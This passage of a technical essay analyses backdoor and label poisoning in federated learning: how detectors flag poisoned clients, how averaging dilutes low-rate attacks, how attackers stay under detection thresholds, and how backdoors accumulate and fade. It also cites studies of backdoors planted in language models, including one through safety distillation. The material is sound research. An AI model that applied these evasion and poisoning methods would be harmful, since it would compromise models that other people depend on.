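Next, the server counts the labels whose $C_i$ exceeds a threshold. With $P$ labels, the threshold is the largest $C_i$ multiplied by the greater of 0.01 and $1/P$. A low count means that a few labels dominated the training, and the server marks a client as suspicious if its count is less than half the median count. Multiplying the whole update by a constant does not change $C_i$, so the attacker cannot avoid this check by scaling the update.

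As a simplified example, assume that $E_i$ is proportional to the number of samples with label $i$, and that the clean data are spread evenly over ten classes. An honest client then has a count of ten. If the attacker gives every poisoned sample the target label, that label makes up $r + (1-r)/10$ of the data and each of the others makes up $(1-r)/10$. Once $r$ exceeds about 18%, the other nine labels drop below the threshold and the count falls to one. Below 18%, the count stays at ten, the same as an honest client's. The cut-off is about 8% with 100 classes and about 0.9% with 1,000, because a dominant label stands out more when each ordinary label is rare. Real cut-offs will differ, since the size of the changes also depends on how badly the model does on each sample.

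An honest client can also have a dominant label. By the same calculation, the doodle client with 35% suns would have a count of one if the rest of its data were spread evenly over the other nine classes. To avoid rejecting such clients, Rieger and colleagues also group similar updates and consider the whole group's labels before deciding. In a network-intrusion test with 70 benign and 30 poisoned updates, the benign ones had clearly higher counts.

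### Measured against actual defences

Chen and colleagues tested whether a defence detects fewer attackers as the poisoned data rate falls. Averaged over five attacks, their defence detected 86.5% of poisoned updates at a rate of 20%, 85.5% at 40%, 92.5% at 60% and 94% at 80%. Detection improved by only 7.5 points as the rate quadrupled, and it fell slightly between 20% and 40%.

Obioma and colleagues argue that even a 10% rate leaves enough of a trace for reliable identification. Their defence, FeRA, runs 64 test images through each client's model and compares its internal responses with those of the global model. It flags clients whose responses changed in an unusually uniform way and whose models align poorly with the global model but closely with another client's. A separate check flags unusually large changes. The server then multiplies flagged updates by 0.1 instead of discarding them.

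The experiment on the effect of the poisoned data rate used Neurotoxin, an attack that makes a backdoor last by planting it in parameters that change slowly.

| Poisoned data rate | Backdoor success under FeRA | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.26% | 89.36% |
| 20% | 1.47% | 91.47% |
| 30% | 1.26% | 91.05% |
| 40% | 1.16% | 90.94% |
| 50% | 0.94% | 90.74% |

In the paper's text, the backdoor's success ranges from 1.16% to 1.47% for poisoned data rates of 10% to 40%, but this range omits the 3.26% at the lowest rate. Success stayed near 1% only at rates of 20% and above. The backdoor succeeded most often at the lowest rate, as we would expect if a lower rate helped the attacker evade the defence.

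These figures measure backdoor success, not detection. Success under a defence depends on how many poisoned updates the server flags, how much influence the flagged ones keep, and how strong the missed ones are. A weak attack that the server misses completely could have the same 1% success rate as a strong attack that it catches every time. Obioma and colleagues report detection rates in a separate test of the filter's thresholds, also with Neurotoxin. In four of those runs, the defence detected 94% of malicious clients, yet backdoor success ranged from 1.36% to 3.16%. Three of the four used identical thresholds but had success rates of 1.36%, 1.47% and 2.36%, so the small differences in success between poisoned data rates of 20% and 50% could be chance.

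FeRA therefore shows that this attack failed when only 10% of a client's data was poisoned, but it does not show whether the server detected the attackers or the attack was too weak to have much effect. Neither defence was tested at a rate below 10%, where the one-step formula predicts the smallest traces.

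## How averaging shrinks a low-rate attack

A poisoned update changes the global model only through the average, which multiplies the update by the client's weight and so shrinks it even if the server detects nothing. The shrinkage is easiest to calculate when each client takes one gradient step per round.

### One local step

With one step and size weighting, every sample has the same weight in the average, whichever client holds it. If the federation has $N$ samples in total, that weight is $1/N$. Grouping the samples into clean and poisoned ones gives

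$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,u_k = (1-\rho)\,\bar c + \rho\,\bar q, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sum_k b_k}{N}$$

where $\bar c$ is the update from all the clean samples pooled together and $\bar q$ is the update from all the poisoned ones. A single computer holding all the data would take exactly this step. The poison enters with weight $\rho$, which is the overall poisoned share.

In the running example, 250 of the 50,000 samples are poisoned, so $\rho$ is 0.5%. The average is the same no matter which clients hold the poisoned samples, because every client computes its gradients on the same model $G_t$.

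McMahan and colleagues call this one-step version FedSGD and use it as a baseline. If the server picks a random subset of clients each round, the equality holds on average but not in every round. If the server weights all clients equally, the average matches the pooled gradient only when every client has the same number of samples.

### Several local steps

The equality fails when clients take more than one local step, because from the second step on they compute their gradients on different models. *FedOBP* (2026) still approximates a round of FedAvg as one gradient step on the combined data.

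Client drift is the distance a client moves from the model it received. *Non-convex composite federated learning with heterogeneous data* (2025) compares training with one and with ten local steps on data that differ between clients. Drift causes no error with one step, but with ten it makes some methods stall near a solution. According to *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), FedAvg on such data settles at a different point from the optimum for the pooled data, and the randomness of small batches can cause some bias even when clients' data are alike.

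The toy model from the detection discussion, in which only poisoned samples move a single weight from 0 towards 1, shows how this can affect a poisoning attack. The table compares one round of FedAvg with the same number of steps on the pooled data, again with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Local steps | Pooled data, 0.5% poisoned | FedAvg, 5 of 100 clients at a 10% rate | FedAvg, 5 of 100 clients at a 100% rate |
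|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.394 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

After 1,000 steps, pooled training has moved the weight 39% of the way, but FedAvg has moved it only 5%. The five compromised clients finished learning the trigger long before the round ended, and the other 95 sent no change in that weight, so one round cannot move it further than the compromised clients' share of the average. The poisoned data rate also stops mattering, since five clients at 10% have the same effect as five at 100%. The displacement depends on the overall poisoned share when clients take few local steps, but on the share of compromised clients when they take many.

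Plain averaging also gives extra influence to clients that take more steps, as *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026) points out. Under FedAvg, all clients make the same number of passes over their data, so a client with twice as much data takes twice as many steps and also gets twice the weight. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned samples to a client's 500 clean ones, the client can move the average about four times as far as before, as long as its update grows in proportion to its steps.

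A correction called step normalisation divides each update by the client's number of steps, $K_k$, and then rescales by the weighted average number of steps, $\bar K$:

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \bar K \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{u_k}{K_k}$$

This removes the advantage of extra steps but not of extra weight, and a client can defeat it by lying about $K_k$. Other methods correct the drift itself. *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (2026) lists SCAFFOLD and FedSplit as methods that preserve the pooled optimum. If the poisoned clients follow such a method faithfully, the optimum is the one for the pooled data, including the poison, which again counts in proportion to its share of all the data.

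### A limit on attackers who stay hidden

The stealth condition of Nguyen and colleagues, which keeps every poisoned model within a distance $\tau$ of a benign one, puts a ceiling on the displacement. Suppose $k$ of $n$ equally weighted clients are compromised, and let $u_i$ be the honest update that compromised client $i$ would have sent and $u_i'$ the one it does send. By the triangle inequality, the average moves by

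$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (u_i' - u_i) \right\rVert \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert u_i' - u_i \rVert < \frac{k}{n}\,\tau$$

With five of 100 clients compromised, the attack can move the average by at most $0.05\,\tau$ in a round, whatever the poisoned data rate or number of local steps. An attacker with more potent samples needs fewer of them to reach this limit but cannot exceed it without exposing the compromised clients.

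The attackers approach the ceiling only if they all push in the same direction, which makes their updates resemble one another. If the five updates are at right angles to one another, they move the average by at most $\sqrt{5}\,\tau/100$, or about $0.022\,\tau$.

If the server doesn't check the updates, there is no $\tau$, and averaging alone does not protect against model poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues attack plain averaging by multiplying the malicious update by a factor such as $10^{20}$, so a single compromised client in a round can ruin the model.

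Data poisoning cannot always do this, even without a detector. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove a limit for softmax regression, a simple classifier that converts weighted sums of the inputs into class probabilities. For a sample with inputs $a$ and label $y$, the gradient for the weights of class $j$ is

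$$a\,\bigl(p_j - \mathbf{1}\{y=j\}\bigr)$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$ and the second term is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. A false label changes only the factor in brackets, which always lies between −1 and 1. The full gradient is never longer than $2\lVert a\rVert$, whatever the label. An attacker who can also edit the inputs has more room, but an image's pixel values have a maximum too.

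### One hundred clients, five compromised

Whether a displacement is large depends on how much honest updates vary. Suppose that 100 equal clients, five of them compromised, take one local step each. Honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 along the direction in which the poison pushes, and having only poisoned samples shifts a client's update by 4 in that direction.

The average of 100 honest updates has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so a different random draw of 100 honest clients would typically move it by about that much.

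| Poisoned data rate | Shift of each compromised client | Shift of the average | Shift of the average ÷ its noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

At a 100% rate, each attacker is easy to spot, because only about one honest client in 30,000 would be that far out in the same direction. The average moves by twice its normal variation. At 10%, attackers are hard to spot, because about a third of honest clients are at least as far out as a typical attacker. But the average moves by only a fifth of its normal variation. If the server rejects every client more than 3 units from its expected update, $\tau$ is 3 and the attackers can move the average by at most 0.15. They could approach that limit with a rate just under 75%. At 10%, they move the average by less than a seventh of the limit.

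The average moves by the same 0.02 whether the attacker puts all 250 poisoned samples on one client, which then shifts by 2, or spreads them over fifty clients, which then shift by 0.04 each. Spreading the samples makes each poisoned client harder to detect without reducing the shift in the average, but the attacker needs access to more clients. An attacker with a single client can move the average by at most 0.04, by poisoning all of that client's data.

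A larger federation does not dilute the attack further if the compromised share stays at 5%. With 10,000 clients, 500 of them compromised at a 10% rate, the average still moves by 0.02, but its noise falls to 0.01, so the displacement is twice the noise. A large federation is protected instead by the difficulty of compromising 500 clients. If the same 100 clients take part in every round, as hospitals would, much of the noise comes from differences between their datasets that stay the same from round to round.

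### Rounds without an attacker

In a phone federation, the server usually picks no compromised client at all. If 0.1% of clients are compromised and the server picks 50 at random, the chance that none of them is compromised is

$$0.999^{50} \approx 95\%$$

Nearly all of the remaining rounds contain exactly one compromised client, which has 2% of the weight. If its poisoned data rate is 10%, the overall poisoned share is 0.2% in that round and 0.01% averaged over many rounds. With the shifts from the hundred-client example, the average moves by 0.008 in a round with one attacker, compared with noise of 0.14.

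Selecting more clients per round makes a round more likely to include an attacker but reduces each attacker's weight in the average. With 500 clients per round, about 39% of rounds contain at least one compromised client, but each client has only 0.2% of the weight. Consistent with this, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of clients per round had no noticeable effect on data poisoning. It did affect model poisoning against plain averaging, because one attacker in a round is enough for that attack to work.

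They also tested how much damage data poisoning does when 0.1% of clients are compromised. The attackers trained only on relabelled samples and had large numbers of them. On CIFAR-10, for example, each compromised client had 50,000, while each honest client had about 50 samples. Still, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. On a dataset of shopping records, it fell from 85.4% to 85.3%. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the paper gives the loss as 2 percentage points in one place and about 5 in another.

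These quantities matter even if the server ignores dataset sizes, because a client with more data takes more local training steps. On FEMNIST, clients made five passes over their data in batches of ten, so an honest client with 20 samples took 10 steps and an attacker with 20,000 took 10,000. When the attackers had no more than 1,000 times as much data as an honest client, the damage on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 was negligible even with 1% of clients compromised.

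When the clients are organisations, the server picks all of them in every round, so sampling provides no protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations that each train on data from many users, and made a small number of the users malicious. They either spread the malicious users evenly, which gave every organisation a low poisoned data rate, or concentrated them in a few organisations. Neither attack had any effect under plain averaging. In the even version, honest users diluted the poison within each organisation, and in the concentrated version, honest organisations diluted it in the average.

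All these attacks were untargeted, and the experiments measured main-task accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that relabelled data can plant a backdoor in federations where the same kind of attack does not lower overall accuracy.

### The error no server can avoid

A client whose data is poisoned but which follows the training procedure sends a correct gradient for the wrong data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, use this description to calculate how much damage remains under the best possible defence. In their setting, a share $f$ of clients, less than half, have entirely poisoned data, and every other client has a poisoned data rate of $r$. For a class of well-behaved loss functions, the unavoidable excess loss is of the order

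$$f\,\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu} + r\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\zeta^2$ measures how much gradients differ between honest clients, $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradients of individual samples differ within a client, and $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. A defence that trims extreme values both within each client and at the server achieves an error of this order. Plain averaging can do much worse, because poisoned samples can be arbitrarily extreme in this theory.

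The error is unavoidable because poison can look the same as rare but genuine data. Suppose 90% of a client's samples have the value 0 and 10% have some larger value. The correct mean is 0 if the larger values are poison, but higher if they are genuine and the poison is hidden among the zeros. The data are identical in both cases, so any method gives the same answer and is wrong in at least one. The same argument applies to a server that sees a few unusual clients.

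A low rate helps the defender less than the hundred-client example suggests. In that example, the potency of the samples is fixed, so cutting the rate from 10% to 1% cuts the displacement by a factor of ten. In the worst case that Farhadkhani and colleagues construct, rarer samples can be more extreme without making the data look too spread out. The poisoned samples can lie 3 units away at a 10% rate and almost 10 units away at 1%, so the error in the mean falls only from 0.33 to 0.10. The excess loss depends on the square of that error, so it still falls by a factor of about eleven.

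Under the same formula, fully poisoning 1% of clients adds an excess loss of about $0.01\,\zeta^2/\mu$, while spreading the same amount of poison over 1% of every client's data adds about $0.01\,\sigma^2/\mu$. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that fully poisoned clients are the greater threat when clients' data differ. Strictly, this holds only when the differences between clients are larger than those between samples on the same client, which is not true of every federation. The theory covers only untargeted attacks, so a small excess loss does not rule out a backdoor.

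### When the plain mean beats robust rules

Peng and colleagues prove that when clients' data differ widely, the plain mean can be a better choice against label poisoning than robust aggregation. Robust aggregation limits or discards unusual updates to reduce the effect of poisoning, but with such varied data, honest updates are unusual too.

Let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the average honest gradient, and let $\xi$ be the largest such distance for an honest client. If a share $f$ of clients is poisoned, the plain mean moves by at most $fA$. This is the stealth bound again, with $A$ in place of the detector's threshold. The lasting error, measured as the squared length of the gradient that remains after training, is of the order

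$$f^2A^2 \ \text{ for the mean}, \qquad \rho_R^2\,\xi^2 \ \text{ for a robust rule}$$

The constant $\rho_R$ measures how closely the robust rule tracks the honest average. For small $f$ it is at least $f/(1-2f)$, and for many rules considerably larger. When $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, no rule that treats clients anonymously can improve on the mean's order of error.

A low poisoned data rate makes the mean a better choice because it keeps $A$ small. The poisoned client's update then differs from the others mainly because of its clean data, as any honest client's would. Discarding that update would remove little poison and might remove most of the examples of some class.

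Peng and colleagues tested this with ten clients training a small network on handwritten digits. One client changed each label $y$ to $9-y$ with a fixed probability. This probability is the client's poisoned data rate, and the poisoned share of all the data is a tenth of it. The table compares the model's accuracy under the mean with its accuracy under LFighter, a defence that groups clients' gradients and discards the group it flags as poisoned.

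| Poisoned data rate | Mean, uneven data | LFighter, uneven data | Mean, very uneven data | LFighter, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.07% | 91.70% | 94.56% | 86.81% |
| 20% | 94.23% | 93.13% | 94.41% | 86.60% |
| 40% | 94.20% | 92.01% | 94.15% | 86.32% |
| 60% | 93.72% | 93.77% | 93.56% | 83.99% |
| 80% | 92.78% | 94.33% | 88.27% | 78.64% |
| 100% | 83.27% | 94.49% | 85.05% | 81.62% |

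On the very uneven data, the mean did better than LFighter at every rate. LFighter was almost 8 percentage points worse even with no poison, presumably because it discarded honest clients. On the moderately uneven data, the mean was ahead at rates up to 40%, but LFighter was ahead by 11 points at 100%. A fully poisoned client is easier to identify, and removing it does more good than harm.

The mean has no advantage in some federations. When Peng and colleagues trained a softmax regression on clients with IID data, the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules. Honest clients send similar updates when their data is IID, so a robust rule loses little by discarding an outlier.

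Accuracy under the mean also did not fall in proportion to the rate. On the very uneven data, raising the rate from 0 to 60% lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point, and raising it from 60% to 100% lowered it by another 8.5. This would make sense if the poisoned client held most of the examples of one digit. As long as correctly labelled images of that digit outnumber mislabelled ones across the federation, the network can still learn the right label. Once they no longer do, it starts to misclassify the whole digit, which accounts for about 10 points of accuracy.

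In the hundred-client example, five attackers with a 10% poisoned data rate move the average by 0.02 in one round. A shift this small does not necessarily mean a small change in the network's behaviour. The calculation does not cover how the network responds to a trigger after the shift, or what happens if the attackers repeat the same push in later rounds.

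## When a small poisoned share still changes the model

In the hundred-client example, five attackers with a 10% poisoned data rate move the average by 0.02 in one round, a fifth of its ordinary variation. It is tempting to conclude that the attack is harmless. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Averaging is linear, so a small poisoned share shifts the global model only slightly in each round.
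2. Clean data push back against the poison.
3. Small shifts do not add up over many rounds.
4. The model's answers change only once the shift passes a threshold.

### Averaging is linear, but the model's answers are not

An attacker cares about the model's answers, which don't necessarily change in proportion to its weights. If every poisoned client deviates half as much, the averaged weights also deviate half as much. But a classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, so a small change in the weights can change the answer when the top two scores are close. A drawing that scores 5.00 for "circle" and 4.99 for "donut" changes class after a tiny shift, while one that scores 5 for "circle" and 1 for "donut" does not.

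Small changes to many weights can also add up. The doodle trigger covers 32 pixels. In a linear classifier, adding 0.02 to the weight that connects each of those pixels to "donut" raises the donut score by 0.64 when the whole patch is white and leaves it unchanged when the patch area is blank.

### Clean data oppose flipped labels but not an absent trigger

Suppose an attacker relabels a share $s$ of the circles as donuts and leaves the images alone. The model cannot tell relabelled circles from the others, so it must give all of them the same probabilities. Its average loss on circles is

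$$-(1-s)\log p_{\text{circle}} - s\log p_{\text{donut}}$$

The loss is lowest when $p_{\text{donut}} = s$, so the model's answer changes only if more than half of the circles have the wrong label. In the example with 250 flipped labels among 5,000 images of one class, the model would learn to give the wrong label a probability of 5%, and further training would not change its answer.

Labels that are wrong at random are even easier to tolerate, because the errors split among many classes. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that certain networks, given enough data, reach the best possible accuracy if the wrong labels fall evenly on the other classes and their share stays below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The limit is 50% with two classes and 90% with ten. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*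 (2017) reports 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten noisy labels for every clean one. If the noisy labels fall evenly on all ten classes, the correct label still appears twice as often as any other. An attacker who flips labels to a single class needs to flip only slightly more than half of them for the wrong label to outnumber the correct one.

The majority rule assumes a model flexible enough to fit the data. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) cites a result that even mild random noise can make simple, typically linear, models do little better than guessing. In federated training, a majority may also not be enough for an attack to succeed. The three malicious doodle clients held 64.3% of the circles, yet their flip succeeded on only 12.6% of test circles. This may be because those clients had 34.3% of the weight in the average, and with many local steps a client's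 weight matters more than its number of samples.

A backdoor doesn't have to compete with clean examples. If no clean drawing has a white patch in the corner, every patched drawing in the training data is labeled "donut", whether the attacker patched five drawings or five hundred. This means 100% of the patched drawings are poisoned, even if they are a tiny share of all the data.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a theorem about two-class problems in which the clean data leave some of the model's features unused and the trigger changes only those features. A learner that fits its training set perfectly will, with high probability, pick up the backdoor once the number of poisoned samples reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on the complexity of the model and on how reliable the backdoor has to be, but not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned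 share can shrink towards zero as the clean data grow. The theorem assumes that the learner reaches a perfect fit and does not cover how long training takes to achieve this.

Many triggers fall between these extremes because clean data partly counteract their effect. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove for a simple linear model that a trigger of a given strength works best along the direction in which clean data vary least. They saw the same pattern in a neural network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) similarly concludes that an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed when clean data do not vary at all in some direction.

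*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that word-prediction models forgot backdoors more quickly when the trigger was a common phrase. The paper suggests this is because honest users also write such phrases and follow them with other words.

### Small shifts add up

If the five attackers take part in every round and always push in the same direction, they move the model by $0.02\,T$ after $T$ rounds. The random part of the average is 0.1 per round, but it points a different way each time, so its total grows only as $0.1\sqrt{T}$.

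| Rounds | Accumulated poison | Accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 400 | 8 | 2 |

The poison's effect exceeds the noise after 25 rounds, assuming the noise is independent from round to round and nothing counteracts the shift in the model.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, show how general the problem is. They study attackers who may send any update and who hide small perturbations within the ordinary variation between honest ones. They prove that any rule that ignores which client sent which update in earlier rounds must, on some problems, leave an error of at least the order of

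$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\delta$ is the share of attackers, $\sigma^2$ the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ the curvature of the loss, which determines how strongly training pulls the model back towards its optimum. With a weak pull, small pushes can accumulate into a large error.

If honest training in the example also exerts a restoring pull that removes a fraction $\kappa$ of the accumulated shift each round, the shift stops growing at $0.02/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 10\%$, it levels off at 0.2, slightly below the accumulated noise of 0.23. With $\kappa = 1\%$, it reaches 2, almost three times the noise of 0.71. Whether small shifts accumulate therefore depends on $\kappa$, which the poisoned data rate does not determine.

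The poisoned updates must also push the model in the same direction. *BackFed* tested an attack that gives each attacker one piece of the trigger, but drew the attackers at random instead of having them all take part together. On CIFAR-10, the split trigger succeeded on 38% of images, compared with 58% for a single fixed patch with the same number of pixels. On handwritten characters, the split trigger succeeded on 0.2% of images and the fixed patch on 65%.

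### A threshold can hide progress

It is largely true that a model's answers change only once the poisoned data rate passes a threshold, but that does not make a low rate safe. The model can partly learn a backdoor while the attack's success rate is still zero.

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, give an example from outside federated learning. They trained a small language model to refuse harmful requests, using a teacher model's feedback on its answers. The teacher had a hidden backdoor that made it comply when a trigger was present. Ten of the roughly 1,000 training prompts contained the trigger. The backdoor worked on almost none of the test requests after eight passes over the data, but on about 67% after sixteen passes over the same data.

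During the first eight passes, the student's and teacher's most likely words were already becoming more alike. Measuring only the success rate would have missed this. But more training did not always produce a backdoor. When the teacher was larger than the student, ten triggered prompts had almost no effect even after sixteen passes. The experiment does not show whether the threshold was higher in this case or could not be reached at all.

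*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models that operate software tools, counted a backdoor as installed if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. Of 161 training runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, while those with about 1,000 or more often did. Near this threshold, the random seed determined whether otherwise identical runs installed it.

### A one-weight model

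A small, illustrative logistic model shows how the threshold, the time and the poisoned share are related. Let $w$ be the weight that connects the trigger to the attacker's label, starting at zero. The rest of the input favours the correct label by a fixed margin $b$. With the trigger, the attacker's label leads by $w - b$, so the answer flips when $w$ exceeds $b$.

Clean samples do not contain the trigger and so do not affect $w$. Each poisoned sample has the loss $\log(1+e^{b-w})$. If the overall poisoned share is $q$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, one gradient step on the pooled data gives

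$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta q}{1+e^{\,w_t-b}}$$

While $w$ is far below $b$, each step adds nearly $\eta q$. At $w = b$, the model is undecided and a step adds half as much. Treating the steps as continuous gives the time to the flip:

$$T = \frac{1}{\eta q}\int_0^b \left(1+e^{\,w-b}\right)dw = \frac{b+1-e^{-b}}{\eta q} \approx \frac{b+1}{\eta q}$$

The approximation is good unless the margin is small. At $b = 4$ it is off by less than 0.4%.

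Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, adds a pull of $-\eta\lambda w$. The weight now stops growing when push and pull balance. To flip the answer, the push must still exceed the pull at $w = b$, where the push is $\eta q/2$ and the pull is $\eta\lambda b$. The flip therefore requires

$$q > 2\lambda b$$

The table uses a margin of 4, a learning rate of 0.1 and, where decay applies, $\lambda = 0.001$. With these values, the minimum share is 0.8%.

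| Overall poisoned share | Steps to flip, no decay | Steps to flip, with decay | Final weight, with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 498 | about 515 | 6.64 |
| 1% | about 4,980 | about 8,500 | 4.29 |
| 0.5% | about 9,960 | never | 3.32 |
| 0.1% | about 49,800 | never | 0.95 |

Without decay, cutting the share to a tenth makes the flip take ten times as long but does not prevent it. With batches of 100, training processes about 4,980 poisoned samples before the flip in every row, counting repeats. This fits the finding in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share.

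With decay, the two lowest shares never flip the answer, however long training lasts. At 0.5%, the trigger's weight still reaches 3.32, which is 83% of the margin of 4 it has to overcome. Real inputs have different margins, and a trigger with that weight would work on inputs with a margin of 3 but fail on those with a margin of 4. A measured success rate can therefore rise gradually with the poisoned share even if each input has a sharp threshold.

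In the hundred-client example, the overall share is 0.5%. With one local step per round and no decay, the flip would take almost 10,000 rounds. With 100 local steps, each attacker makes up to 100 times as much progress per round, and the flip would take a little over 100 rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* puts phone training at about 500 to 10,000 rounds, so an attack with the same poisoned data rate could fail or succeed depending on how many local steps clients take per round.

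### What acts as decay in practice

Weight decay, which penalises large model weights during training, can slow or stop a backdoor. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) gradually increased how much the poisoned samples counted in the training loss and measured how quickly different classifiers learned the trigger. Classifiers trained with a stronger penalty learned it more slowly. For one type of nonlinear classifier, some settings kept accuracy on clean images high while the backdoor mostly failed, though stronger triggers left fewer such settings.

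Stopping early had a smaller effect in their tests with neural networks. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a backdoor in a ResNet-18 image classifier succeeded on 42% of test images after ten passes and 53% after fifty. In the larger ResNet-50, the success rate rose from 72% to 81%.

A theorem by Manoj and Blum also limits the attacker. If the trigger is no larger than the margin between the two classes and the learner cannot use large weights, enough poisoned samples will prevent it from fitting the clean and poisoned data together perfectly, and the leftover error is a warning sign.

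Clean data that contain the trigger are another source of resistance. Suppose a share $c$ of all samples carry the trigger with their correct labels, and have the same margin as the poisoned ones. At $w = b$, they push the weight down with strength $\eta c/2$, and the condition for a flip becomes

$$q > c + 2\lambda b$$

Without weight decay, this is again the majority rule, which requires the poisoned samples to outnumber the clean ones among inputs with the trigger. An attacker with 0.5% of the data would fail if 0.6% of the data were correctly labelled examples with the same trigger. For an unusual patch, $c$ is zero, so only the decay term remains.

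More generally, the decay comes from the shape of the honest clients' loss. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, derive how the effect of an attack, $\delta$, changes in a later round with no attackers. With $m$ equally weighted clients, it is approximately

$$\delta_t \approx \left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}\prod_{i}\left(I-\eta H_{k,i}\right)\right]\delta_{t-1}$$

Here $H_{k,i}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of client $k$'s loss at local step $i$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the loss curves upwards, honest training pulls the model back and $\delta$ shrinks. Where the loss is flat, $H\delta$ is zero and $\delta$ does not change. In their experiments, $H\delta$ was close to zero when attacks were effective. The weight in the one-feature model is an extreme case because clean samples never use it, so training on them does not change it.

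### Forgetting between poisoned rounds

How long an attack's effects last depends on how much honest training uses the affected weights. This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Neurotoxin* (2022) describes backdoors as temporary, because an honest client may at any time overwrite a weight that the backdoor needs, while Sun and colleagues saw attack effects last for many rounds.

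BackFed measured forgetting in a fairly realistic setting. In its CIFAR-10 tests, 100 clients first trained a model for 2,000 rounds without attackers. Then an attacker controlled ten of the clients for 300 rounds and poisoned 20 of every 64 samples on them, for an overall poisoned share of about 3.1%. The server picked ten clients at random each round, so the number under the attacker's control varied. Training continued for 300 rounds after the attack stopped.

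The table gives results under plain averaging. "Lifespan" is the number of rounds after the attack for which the success rate stayed above 50%.

| Trigger and dataset | ASR, last 30 attack rounds | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 263 |
| Fixed patch, handwritten characters | 65.2% | 48 |
| Rare inputs, CIFAR-10 | 46.6% | 0 |
| Rare inputs, handwritten characters | 91.6% | 198 |
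| Generated trigger (IBA), CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 299 |

The fixed patch faded much faster on handwritten characters, although it started from a higher success rate there. Some of the other lifespans are poor measures of forgetting. The backdoor based on rare inputs barely reached 50% on CIFAR-10, so it had very little success to lose. The generated trigger succeeded up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, so a model that had completely forgotten the attack might still count as backdoored.

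A fixed cut-off can mislead even without a high background rate. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of targeted attacks on federated models, counted how many rounds the backdoor stayed above several levels after an attack. Across eighteen configurations, it stayed above 50% for only 1 to 10 rounds, but above 25% for 272 to 387.

BackFed attributes the fading of fixed patches to continued training on ordinary images, which strengthens the link between natural features and correct labels. In the one-weight model, this would mean a larger margin $b$. A trigger weight of 4.29 exceeds a margin of 4 but not a margin of 5, so clean training can disable a backdoor without changing the trigger's weight or including the trigger in the training data.

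The server can speed up or slow down both learning and forgetting by multiplying the average update by a server learning rate before adding it to the global model. In BackFed's tests with the fixed patch, a higher rate made the backdoor stronger during the attack but also made the model recover faster afterwards. A rate of 0.1 slowed the attack but made the backdoor last longer. BackFed recommends a compromise of 0.4 to 0.6.

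The simple model with a restoring pull predicts this trade-off. A server rate $s$ scales the poisoned push from 0.02 to $0.02s$ and the pull from $\kappa$ to $s\kappa$. They still balance at $0.02/\kappa$, but the global model approaches that level, and later recovers from it, at a speed proportional to $s$. In this simple model, a low server rate therefore protects against a short attack but not against one that lasts long enough.

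Forgetting matters most when attackers take part only occasionally. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, calculate two extremes for a related system in which one randomly chosen trainer updates the model at each step. Suppose a trainer is malicious with probability $p$ and the backdoor needs $\tau$ malicious steps. If honest steps leave the attacker's progress intact, the expected time is

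$$\frac{\tau}{p}$$

If a single honest step wipes out all progress, the attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps in a row, and the expected time becomes

$$\frac{1-p^\tau}{(1-p)\,p^\tau}$$

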